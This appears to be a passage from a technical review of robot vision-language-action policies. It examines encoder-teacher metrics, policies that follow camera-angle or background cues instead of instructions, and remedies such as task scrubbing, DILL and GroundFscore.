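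The eleven included a version of C-RADIOv3, the teacher that had worked best for OpenVLA. With π0.5, it barely changed the success rate in ordinary scenes and lowered the rate in altered scenes to 34.38%.

Training length also affected the result. With VGGT, a network trained to recover three-dimensional geometry, π0.5 was 5.25 points ahead in ordinary scenes after 5,000 steps. The lead had disappeared by 25,000 steps, and by 50,000 the policy was 12.88 points behind in altered scenes. Most of its failures involved misplacing the gripper, even though VGGT was supposed to improve its spatial perception.

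Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict which teachers would help without training a policy for each one. They first tried two measures from research on image generation. The first was a linear probe's accuracy at classifying photographs by object. The second measured spatial structure as the average similarity between nearby patches of an image minus the average similarity between distant ones. Neither correlated significantly with success, so they proposed the behavioral structure metric, which compares an expert's actions in scenes that a teacher represents similarly.

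To compute it, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 states from each task's demonstrations. For each state, they averaged the teacher's features over each of three camera images, scaled the averages to the same length and joined them into one vector. They then found the ten states from the same task whose vectors were most similar to its own.

The behavioural distance between two states compares the next 50 steps of the expert's actions:

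d(i, j) = √(average of (aᵢ − aⱼ)² over 50 steps and 14 numbers per step).

The 14 numbers are six joint positions and a gripper opening for each arm. The joint positions are relative to the current state, and all the numbers are rescaled to comparable ranges. The score for a task is

1 − average over states i of (Dₙ(i) / Dᵣ(i)),

where Dₙ(i) is the mean behavioural distance from state i to its ten nearest neighbours, and Dᵣ(i) is the expected distance to a random other state of the same task. The final score is the average over the 16 tasks. If neighbours differ by 0.2 on average and random states by 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means that the neighbours are no more alike in behaviour than random states, and 1 is the maximum.

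| Measure of the teacher | Correlation with success in ordinary scenes | Correlation with success in altered scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object-recognition probe | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Spatial structure | −0.30 | −0.52 |
| Behavioral structure | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Only the 0.87 is statistically significant, though the −0.52 comes close (p = 0.056). The 0.87 stayed between 0.82 and 0.89 when the number of neighbours or action steps changed.

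### How much depends on a few teachers

The three reference teachers among the fourteen are a network with random weights, a π0 policy fine-tuned on the same tasks, and a π0.5 policy trained on demonstrations from the altered scenes. The random network has the lowest behavioral score and produced the worst policy, while this π0.5 policy has the highest score and produced the best. Without these three, the published scores give a correlation of 0.74 for altered scenes, which is still strong for eleven teachers.

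However, two of the eleven teachers, MAE and VC-1, account for nearly all of the correlation. They scored far lower than the other nine and led to the worst policies. Without them, the correlation is 0.01, so the metric did not predict which of the other nine would lead to better policies, whose success rates in altered scenes ranged from 30% to 48%.

Spatial structure also correlates with success much more strongly on the eleven off-the-shelf encoders than on the full set. The correlation on those eleven is −0.70, almost as strong as the behavioral metric's 0.74. The case for behavioral structure over spatial structure therefore depends heavily on the three reference teachers.

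MAE and VC-1 were both trained to fill in hidden parts of images, a task that favors features that capture visual detail. Both scored above 0.52 in ordinary scenes and below 0.18 in altered ones, plausibly because textures and lighting dominate their features. If so, the metric may mainly measure a teacher's sensitivity to the changes used in the test.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a teacher will help. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a teacher that scores clearly above the policy it will train. The fine-tuned π0 met this condition, scoring 0.669 in ordinary scenes and 0.636 in altered ones, compared with 0.591 and 0.497 for π0.5 before fine-tuning. Yet using it as the teacher lowered π0.5's success rate by 1.13 points in ordinary scenes and 9.13 points in altered ones. A π0 policy fine-tuned on the same demonstrations succeeded in only 20.63% of altered scenes, so a policy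 can have features with a high behavioral score and still usually fail in those scenes.

### Can a cue raise the score?

In the room with the ball, an encoder can get a perfect score by representing only a cue. Suppose it outputs only the background colour, and the expert's actions in two states differ by 0 when the ball is on the same side and by 1 when it is on opposite sides. In the training pictures, every state's nearest neighbours have the same background and therefore the same ball position, so the score is 1, the same as for an encoder that outputs only the ball's side. If all four combinations of background and ball side are equally common, half of the neighbours require the opposite action, as do about half of random states, and the score falls to about 0.

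The scores of the network with random weights suggest that something similar happens in the robot data. This network had learned nothing about objects, yet it scored 0.495 in ordinary scenes, higher than VGGT and another geometry network. In an unchanging setting, pictures that look alike tend to come from similar moments in a task, so visual resemblance alone can predict the expert's next actions. In altered scenes, the same network scored only 0.080.

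Altering the scenes removes only some cues. Zhang and colleagues changed the textures and lighting and added distractors, but the robot's arms remained visible. The arms' posture indicates how far the task has progressed, which helps predict the next movement. An encoder that represented the arms well and the block poorly could therefore score well even in altered scenes.

A stricter version would compare states where the arms have the same posture but the block is in different places. If the teacher's nearest neighbours still predicted the expert's movements, its features would have to represent the block's position or something that varies with it. Testers could remove any remaining correlation between the block's position and the rest of the scene by varying the position independently.

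### Weaker policies and real robots

Zhang and colleagues also used DINOv2 as the teacher for four different policies. The change in average success is in points.

| Policy | Behavioral score before fine-tuning | Success without a teacher | Change with DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.314 | 17.50% | +8.25 |
| SmolVLA | 0.459 | 31.56% | +4.31 |
| π0 | 0.522 | 46.56% | −4.69 |
| π0.5 | 0.544 | 71.06% | −11.94 |

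DINOv2 scored 0.509. As the metric predicts, it helped the two policies that scored lower and harmed the two that scored higher. But ranking the policies by their success without a teacher gives the same order, so the results would fit equally well if any reasonable teacher helped weak policies and interfered with strong ones. This could also explain why teacher-matching helped OpenVLA in Kachaev and colleagues' experiments.

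Results with OpenVLA-OFT provide some evidence against that simpler explanation. Using DINOv2 as the teacher raised the model's average success by 8.25 points, while using DA3, a geometry network whose behavioral score was only slightly above the policy's, raised it by 2.19. DINOv2 had the higher behavioral score, but a comparison of two teachers can't show that this is why it helped more.

For SmolVLA, a small VLA, Zhang and colleagues turned the teacher off after 10,000 of 30,000 steps, once the policy's behavioral score had stopped rising above the teacher's. Average success reached 36.19%, compared with 31.56% without a teacher and 35.88% with DINOv2 throughout. Stopping early removed two-thirds of the teacher-matching steps without measurably lowering success. Using VGGT as the teacher raised the average slightly, to 33.00%, although its behavioral score was below SmolVLA's. That goes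 against the rule, but the gain is small enough to be due to chance.

They then trained SmolVLA on a real two-armed robot and tested each version in 60 trials. The robot succeeded in 22 trials with DINOv2 and early stopping, 18 without a teacher and 12 with VGGT. The order matches the metric's prediction, but chance could easily explain the difference between 22 and 18. In the altered scenes, it succeeded in 6 of 30 trials with DINOv2 and 3 without a teacher.

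### When changing the encoder helps

In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the behavioral metric on the policies themselves. For each recorded robot episode, they took one image with its instruction and the movement that followed. They checked how much an episode's ten nearest neighbours in a policy's features overlapped with its ten nearest neighbours in movement. Across 12 VLAs, their reported score, a refined version of this overlap, correlated with success at 0.717 (95% confidence interval 0.436 to 0.912).

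This result comes from different policies and robot data, so it is more plausible that the relation between features and movement matters. But the score has the same weakness as the behavioral metric. If episodes filmed in one kitchen mostly show one kind of movement, a policy's features can produce a large overlap just by representing the kitchen. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that the relationship is only correlational, and that policies with similar scores can differ in success.

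They used the score to compare two VLAs trained in the same way, except that one had a frozen image encoder and so could not change its inherited visual features. The frozen version scored 41% lower, meaning its features matched the robot's movements less closely, and it succeeded 40% less often. Comparing two policies is not enough to establish that the lower score caused the failures.

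## Robot policies that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

The teacher-matching experiments tested robots in altered scenes, but those scenes did not put a cue in conflict with the target. That conflict is easier to create for a policy that takes instructions, because the target is given in words and the cue is in the image. If each task had its own camera angle in training, a tester can swap the angles and see whether the robot still follows the instruction.

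### Viewpoints that give the task away

Xing and colleagues, whose π0 robot carried out the wrong instruction in this kind of test, also ran a controlled version in simulation, using LIBERO tasks in which a robot puts a bowl on a plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and each instruction names the starting place. The researchers divided the tasks into two groups, rendered each group from its own range of camera angles, and swapped the ranges for the test.

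The experimenters removed a second bowl from the original scenes, so a robot could have found the remaining one by sight. In the least favourable settings, the policies still never succeeded in the swapped scenes. An unfamiliar camera angle alone might cause failure, so people watched a video of every trial to judge which task the robot attempted. They scored a trial 1 if the robot clearly attempted the task that went with the viewpoint, 0 if it attempted the instructed task, and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous.

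The shortcut score fell when each group covered a wider range of viewpoints or when the two groups' ranges were closer together. As conditions improved, the policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the instructed task, so this first change could not be seen in the success rate. More bowl positions per group also helped MiniVLA (a small VLA) and π0, but not a policy that received only images. Xing and colleagues suggest that this policy had trouble identifying which features mattered because it had no instruction.

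More variety can also make the problem worse. Raising the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, with a different one for each task, reduced MiniVLA's success in the crossed scenes to zero. Success fell because the change made viewpoint and task more dependent, by the paper's measure 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)). With ten equally common tasks and two viewpoints, the task carries 3.32 bits and the viewpoint 1 bit, all of which is information about the task. The score is 2 / 4.32, or 0.46, and each viewpoint still leaves five possible tasks. With one viewpoint per task, the score is 1 and the viewpoint alone determines the task.

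Large robot datasets have a similar structure. Xing and colleagues examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occur in more than one part. They measured the visual diversity of each part as

1 / (average of e^(−20 d²) over pairs of images),

where d is the distance between two images' features in pretrained vision encoders. Every part scored far below common photograph collections, the most recent by several orders of magnitude. The exponential exaggerates such gaps. If every pair of images were 0.5 apart, the score would be about 150, and if every pair were 1 apart, it would be about 485 million.

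Three policies trained on this collection picked up a Coke can in simulation when told to put a spoon on a towel. The two tasks come from different parts of the collection, which fits the explanation, but Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which features the policies used.

On a real robot, π0 relied less on the camera angle after training with added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0, and success in crossed tests, which pair each original instruction with the other's viewpoint, rose from 20% to 75%, with ten trials per condition. The training data still showed each original instruction from only one viewpoint. But each viewpoint now came with two instructions, so training penalised a policy that ignored the words. Using an image generator to show each recording from the other viewpoint helped less,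 with a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success.

### The same data, different policies

Xing and colleagues traced the shortcut to the data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) kept the data the same and compared policies. They fine-tuned seven VLAs on two LIBERO tasks, with a small, medium or large difference between the two viewpoints. They counted a crossed trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the other task's bowl position than to the instructed one.

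At the largest difference, π0 succeeded in none of the crossed trials and took the shortcut in 99% of them. SmolVLA succeeded in 10% and never took the shortcut. π0 was skilfully doing the wrong task, while SmolVLA mostly did neither task, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

Some of the seven were versions of SmolVLA with a different vision-language backbone. Changing the backbone generally made performance worse, and the version with PaliGemma, the backbone that π0 uses, was the most prone to shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average on vision-language benchmarks, but the policy built on it had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate. With only three replacement backbones, it is hard to tell which property matters, but the comparison shows that the dataset alone doesn't determine whether a policy takes the shortcut.

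### Action margin

Gerigk and colleagues wanted to estimate a policy's shortcut rate without running the robot. Their measure uses the final-layer representation at the positions where the network computes its action, averaged over those positions. For a crossed input x, call this h(x). Let c_task be the average representation for the training pairing with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the training pairing with the same viewpoint. The action margin is

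m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

It lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the representation is closer to the pairing that shares the cue.

In the room with the ball, the ball's side can stand in for the instruction. The representation (T, 3Z) maps the state with the ball on the left and a white background to (1, −3). The training state with the same ball position is at (1, 3), a distance of 6 away, and the training state with the same background is at (−1, −3), a distance of 2 away. The two training states are 6.32 apart, so the margin is (6 − 2) / 6.32 = 0.63. The other crossed state also has a margin of 0.63. With the representation (3T, Z), both margins would be −0.63.

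Gerigk and colleagues first normalise each number in the representation, a step this calculation leaves out. Scaling both numbers to the same spread would turn (T, 3Z) into (T, Z) and bring the margin to 0. After normalisation, the margin depends on how many numbers vary with the cue rather than how large they are. A representation with one copy of the target and three of the cue, (T, Z, Z, Z), would score 0.37.

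Each crossed input pairs the first image of a demonstration with a swapped instruction, so the test needs no new images. Using only first images and fixing the random noise from which the policy generates its action keeps differences in the robot's progress or in the noise from affecting the distances.

Across the 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint difference, Kendall's tau between the average margin and the shortcut rate was 0.83. Kendall's tau compares every pair of combinations and counts how often the two measures rank them in the same order. If there were no ties, 0.83 would mean agreement on about 192 of the 210 pairs. The reported p-value of about one in seven million is too low, because each policy appears three times and several policies share most of their design.

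The margin is one of the few geometric measures of robot policies' representations that have been checked against crossed behaviour. But the final layer feeds directly into the predicted movement, so a close match with behaviour is less surprising there than at the image encoder's output. A high margin also doesn't show whether the encoder, the backbone or the action head is responsible.

### Where the image and the instruction take effect

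To find out, Gerigk and colleagues used an intervention called attention knockout. In each layer, the action positions gather information from the image, the instruction, the robot's own state and one another, with attention weights that add up to 1. Knockout sets the weights for one source to zero in a chosen layer and rescales the others so that they still add up to 1. Its effect is

Δm = margin with full attention − margin after knockout.

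If the margin falls from 0.63 to 0.10 when the action positions cannot attend to the image, Δm is 0.53. This means that attention to the image was pushing the representation towards the cue. A negative Δm means that attention to the blocked source was pushing the representation towards the instructed task.

This analysis covered π0, SmolVLA and a version of SmolVLA with an older backbone, averaging over the first ten images of each trajectory. In all three, attention to the image in early layers pushed the action representation towards the cue. In later layers, attention to the instruction pushed SmolVLA's representation back towards the instructed task, but in the policies more prone to shortcuts this effect was weak or reversed.

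The result suggests that a policy can take in the cue without acting on it, provided later layers use the instruction. It doesn't fully isolate the image's contribution, because removing the image also increases the attention on the instruction. If an action position gives 60% of its attention to the image, 30% to the instruction and 10% to everything else, removing the image raises the instruction's weight to 75%. A lower margin could come from losing the image, from the added weight on the instruction, or both. The experiment also measures a change in the margin, not in the robot's behaviour, so interpreting the result depends on the correlation across the 21 combinations.

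### Language share

Gerigk and colleagues defined another measure to track the balance between instruction and image during training. They draw a line through the two training averages in the representation space. S_L is how far the representation moves along this line, on average, when they change the instruction and keep the image. S_V is how far it moves when they switch to images from the other viewpoint and keep the instruction. Then

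language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|).

For the unscaled representation (T, 3Z), the line runs in the direction (1, 3). Changing T changes the first number by 2, which moves the representation 0.63 along the line. Changing Z changes the second number by 6, which moves it 5.69 along the line. The language share is 0.63 / (0.63 + 5.69), or 10%. With (3T, Z), it would be 90%.

Without special training, language share rose too little during fine-tuning or fell. It started higher in policies already trained on other robot data, perhaps because the varied tasks in that data had required them to use instructions.

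### Making the cue unreliable during training

Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image representation alone. It receives the average of the visual tokens before they enter the backbone. The total loss is

loss = action loss + w × classification loss,

where w sets the strength of the scrubbing. The classifier learns to reduce its loss in the usual way. On the way back to the image encoder, however, the gradient changes sign, so the encoder learns to make the classifier fail.

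Suppose the encoder outputs 3Z and a head learns to move left when this number is positive. If the encoder then changes its output to −3Z to defeat the classifier, the head is wrong on every training picture. A head that uses the instruction instead is unaffected. The policy can no longer rely on the cue to choose actions, even though the image still contains it.

This works because the target is given in words, which the classifier doesn't receive. In the original room, the target is also in the image, so scrubbing would disturb information about the ball's position as readily as information about the background.

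The table shows results before and after scrubbing at the largest viewpoint difference, averaged over three training seeds. Each seed had 40 trials for each of the four pairings of task and viewpoint.

| Policy | Crossed success | Shortcuts | Success on familiar pairings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
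| SmolVLA, untrained action head | 4% → 64% | 17% → 0% | 34% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing produces a large change in π0's behavior and barely lowers its success on familiar pairings. But the scrubbed π0 still fails in 52% of crossed trials, compared with 31% of familiar ones, so removing the shortcut did not make the two equally easy. With π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of the three seeds. The third still followed the viewpoint in most crossed trials, and average success on familiar pairings dropped by 21 points.

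SmolVLA improved by 63 points although it had never taken the shortcut. The viewpoint may have been interfering with its actions without leading it to the other bowl position, in which case the shortcut rate understates the viewpoint's influence. SmolVLA normally keeps its image encoder and backbone frozen, so Gerigk and colleagues added a small trainable adapter for the scrubbing to act on. If the unscrubbed version lacked this adapter, its extra parameters could also explain some of the improvement.

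Gerigk and colleagues also chose w separately for each policy and environment, based partly on how well one seed did in crossed trials. For LIBERO, the values ranged from 0.5 for π0 to 12 for MiniVLA. A designer without crossed trials could not tune the method this way, and the paper lists choosing w from familiar pairings alone as an open problem.

### A background cue and a physical robot

The next test closely resembles the room with the ball. In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, a robot was told to place a cube on either a blue mat to the left or a red mat to the right. In all 400 training demonstrations, the background was brown when the cube went on the left and white when it went on the right.

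Without scrubbing, four of the five policies followed the background in every crossed trial. Yet their success rates on familiar pairings were 90% to 97%, so the usual test would not have revealed this. SmolVLA again took no shortcuts and succeeded in 5% of crossed trials.

Scrubbing raised success on crossed pairings to 86% for SmolVLA, 83% for the version with the older backbone and 62% for π0, with no shortcuts in any of the three. It worked less well on two other models. The SmolVLA version with an untrained action head stopped taking shortcuts, but its success on familiar pairings fell from 95% to 50%. For π0.5, success on crossed pairings and the shortcut rate were both 39%, and success on familiar pairings fell from 97% to 57%.

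Gerigk and colleagues instructed a physical two-armed robot to place a cup on the left or the right. In one condition, a purple cup always went left and a green cup right. In another, the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background. The researchers trained one seed per condition and ran 40 crossed trials.

| Cue and policy | Crossed success | Shortcuts | Success on familiar pairings |
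| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup colour, SmolVLA | 77.5% → 95% | 0% → 2.5% | 95% → 95% |
| Cup colour, older backbone | 57.5% → 87.5% | 17.5% → 0% | 95% → 90% |
| Colour and towel, SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| Colour and towel, older backbone | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

The policy with the older backbone usually followed the instruction when cup colour was the only cue, but never when the towel was present. SmolVLA took no shortcuts in either simulator but took some in the physical tests, so a policy that seems resistant to one cue may still follow another. The physical tests did not include π0.5, the policy that scrubbing had helped least reliably in simulation, and they used only one seed, which is not enough to estimate how often the method fails.

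### The cue was still readable

During training, accuracy fell to chance or below for both the scrubbing classifier and a second classifier of the same design that had no influence on the policy. From these results alone, one would conclude that scrubbing had erased the cue from the image representation.

But after training ended, new linear probes could again consistently identify the task from the images. An image contains no instruction, so the probes must have relied on features that were correlated with the task in training, such as the viewpoint. The two results are compatible because the encoder kept changing during training. If it switches between 3Z and −3Z, a classifier that learns slowly is always out of date. Once the encoder is frozen, a new probe has only one version to learn.

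This is a trained counterpart of the invented head that reads only the first number in (T, 3Z). The cue was easy to decode, but policies such as the scrubbed π0 did not follow it, so a tester who used the probe to measure shortcut reliance would have wrongly judged the scrubbing a failure. It also matters when a probe is trained, because one trained alongside a changing encoder can miss information that a probe trained on the finished encoder can easily decode.

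### A high language share and the wrong task

Scrubbing raised language share sharply, so Gerigk and colleagues tried to raise it more directly. They removed the classifier and penalized the average attention from the action positions to the image. Language share rose above 90% in every policy they tested.

| Policy | Crossed success | Shortcuts | Success on familiar pairings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
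| SmolVLA | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 56% | 0% | 59% |
| π0 | 3% | 68% | 57% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 79% | 50% |

The penalty worked almost as well as scrubbing for the two SmolVLA policies. The other two policies had a language share above 90% and still mostly did the task that went with the viewpoint.

Gerigk and colleagues explain that the amount of attention measures information flow only partly. For example, the instruction's positions can pick up information about the image, which the action positions then receive without attending to the image. A policy with little direct attention to the image can therefore still follow the viewpoint. This doesn't explain the high language share if they measured it by their own formula, because S_V would include any change in what reached the action positions when the image changed, whatever the route.

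The formula can fail for a simpler reason. Language share measures how much each input moves the final representation, but the network may act on only a small part of that representation. For example, a representation could contain ten copies of the instruction T and one copy of the cue Z, all of the same size. Its language share would be 10/11, or 91%, but if the last step of the network uses only the copy of Z, the policy follows the cue every time. The measure also uses only the first image of each trajectory, so it would miss a cue that starts to control the policy once the arm is moving.

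The same invented representation has an action margin of −0.65, which would wrongly suggest that the policy follows instructions. The correlation of 0.83 came from policies not trained to have a favourable representation, so it may not hold for policies trained with a penalty that reshapes the representation. The penalised π0 and π0.5 would be good policies to test this on.

### DILL: similarity at the input to the action head

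*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces DILL, a method for reshaping a policy's representation. DILL first trains two video encoders. One learns to give a clip the same features when its viewpoint, lighting or background changes. The other learns to give different clips the same features when they share those conditions. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's features for the next stretch of video, and to keep its representation of the current scene statistically separate from the second encoder's features.

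To check the result, they compare the representations that enter the action head. Task pairs show the same robot movement under different visual conditions, and domain pairs show different movements under the same conditions. The score is

gap = average cosine similarity of task pairs − average cosine similarity of domain pairs.

In the room, (T, 3Z) has a similarity of −0.8 when only the background changes and 0.8 when only the ball moves, so the gap is −1.6. With (3T, Z), the gap is 1.6. The gap was −0.18 (0.52 − 0.70) for the ordinary policy that Kim and colleagues used as a baseline and 0.39 (0.94 − 0.55) for DILL.

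They also trained linear probes to identify the viewpoint, lighting or sensor noise from the same representations. Average accuracy was 64.4% for the baseline and 25.4% for DILL, with chance at 21.7%. Gerigk and colleagues' probes could still detect the cue in their scrubbed policies, but they were trained on the image representation rather than the input to the action head, which was used here. A single policy could produce both results if it discarded the cue between those two points.

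Kim and colleagues also ran a crossed test, with five LIBERO tasks seen only from the left in training and five only from the right.

| Policy | Success on familiar pairings | Crossed success | Shortcut score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Baseline with DILL's augmented data | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Prediction of ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without separation of the current scene | 60% | 44% | 6% |
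| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The augmented data raised success on familiar pairings by 14 points but barely reduced the shortcut. Future prediction, which gives the method its name, also improved success on familiar pairings but was not needed to avoid the shortcut. On a real robot trained with red targets always seen from the left and blue ones from the right, DILL raised success on crossed pairings from 29.7% to 80.2% and reduced the shortcut rate from 47.2% to zero.

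The crossed test is good evidence for the method but weak evidence for the gap as a measure. Kim and colleagues report the gap at the action head for only two policies, the baseline and DILL, so any measure that differs between them will either match the order of their shortcut rates or reverse it. Computing the gap for all six variants would have been more informative. The training also rewards DILL's encoders for making task pairs similar, so a larger gap is partly a direct result of that training, much as the high language share resulted from the attention penalty.

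A large gap doesn't guarantee that a policy interprets instructions well either. When a benchmark reworded the instructions, DILL's success rate fell from 81.6% to 2.9%. DILL could tell the training instructions apart in the crossed tests, but it may have learned to do so by recognising particular sentences.

### PerturBot: a score for the actions themselves

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) proposes an offline score called GroundFscore, which uses only the policy's predicted movements and not its internal representations. The score is based on two kinds of edit to a recorded input. A null edit, such as adding an object away from the robot's path, should leave the predicted movement unchanged. A causal edit, such as naming a different object, should change it by a known amount, which the researchers obtain from two expert recordings that start from the same state.

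The spurious response R is the size of the change after null edits, relative to the size of the correct movement. The causal sensitivity S is the share of the required change that the policy makes after causal edits. Both are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the score is

GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that makes 80% of the required changes and has a spurious response of 30% scores 0.75. A policy that ignores the input scores 0 because it has no causal sensitivity, even though it has no spurious response.

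Liu and colleagues computed the score separately for visual, language and motor edits on 100 recorded observations. They used it to compare versions of π0.5 trained to put a named object in a named container. As the number of ordinary demonstrations rose from 125 to 1,000, success rose from 30% to 48%, but the average score rose only from 0.21 to 0.25. With 1,000 demonstrations, an object held near the wrist camera still diverted the robot in 66% of trials, compared with 74% with 125. Their training method adds distracting objects to images, uses more detailed instructions, and includes relabelled recordings of random and failed movements. With 500 demonstrations, it raised success from 42% to 84% and the average score from 0.24 to 0.57.

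They checked the score against the robot's behaviour in trials designed to expose shortcuts, such as trials with the distracting object or a grasp that closes on nothing. Across 36 trained policies (12 training conditions with three seeds each), the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding these failures (95% interval 0.49 to 0.86). Ordinary task success had a correlation of only 0.31. 1 − R alone had a correlation of 0.44 and ranked a policy without a wrist camera above the baseline. That policy was rarely distracted, but it succeeded at the task only 26% of the time.

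| Measure | What it compares | Check against behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action margin | Distances in the final action representation | Shortcut rate in crossed viewpoint trials, 21 combinations |
| DILL's similarity gap | Similarities at the input to the action head | Two policies that also took crossed tests, no correlation reported |
| GroundFscore | Predicted movements before and after an edit | Distractor and empty-grasp trials, 36 policies |

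The behavioural check on GroundFscore did not vary task and viewpoint independently. Liu and colleagues came closer in a separate RoboTwin test, where they set up the scene for one task and gave the instruction for another task with the same object, such as moving a stapler instead of pressing it. The ordinary policy did the scene's usual task in 52% of trials and the instructed task in 36%. The policy trained with the full method did the usual task in 19% and the instructed task in 71%. When the detailed instructions were removed from training, the policy did the usual task in 43%. None of these policies were among the 36 in the GroundFscore check, so the trials support the training method but don't test whether the language part of GroundFscore predicts this kind of failure.

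GroundFscore would probably have detected the failure in the penalised π0. If the policy's predicted movement stayed the same when the instruction changed, its causal sensitivity would be low, whatever its language share. Like a crossed test, though, the score cannot show whether the encoder or the head causes the failure.
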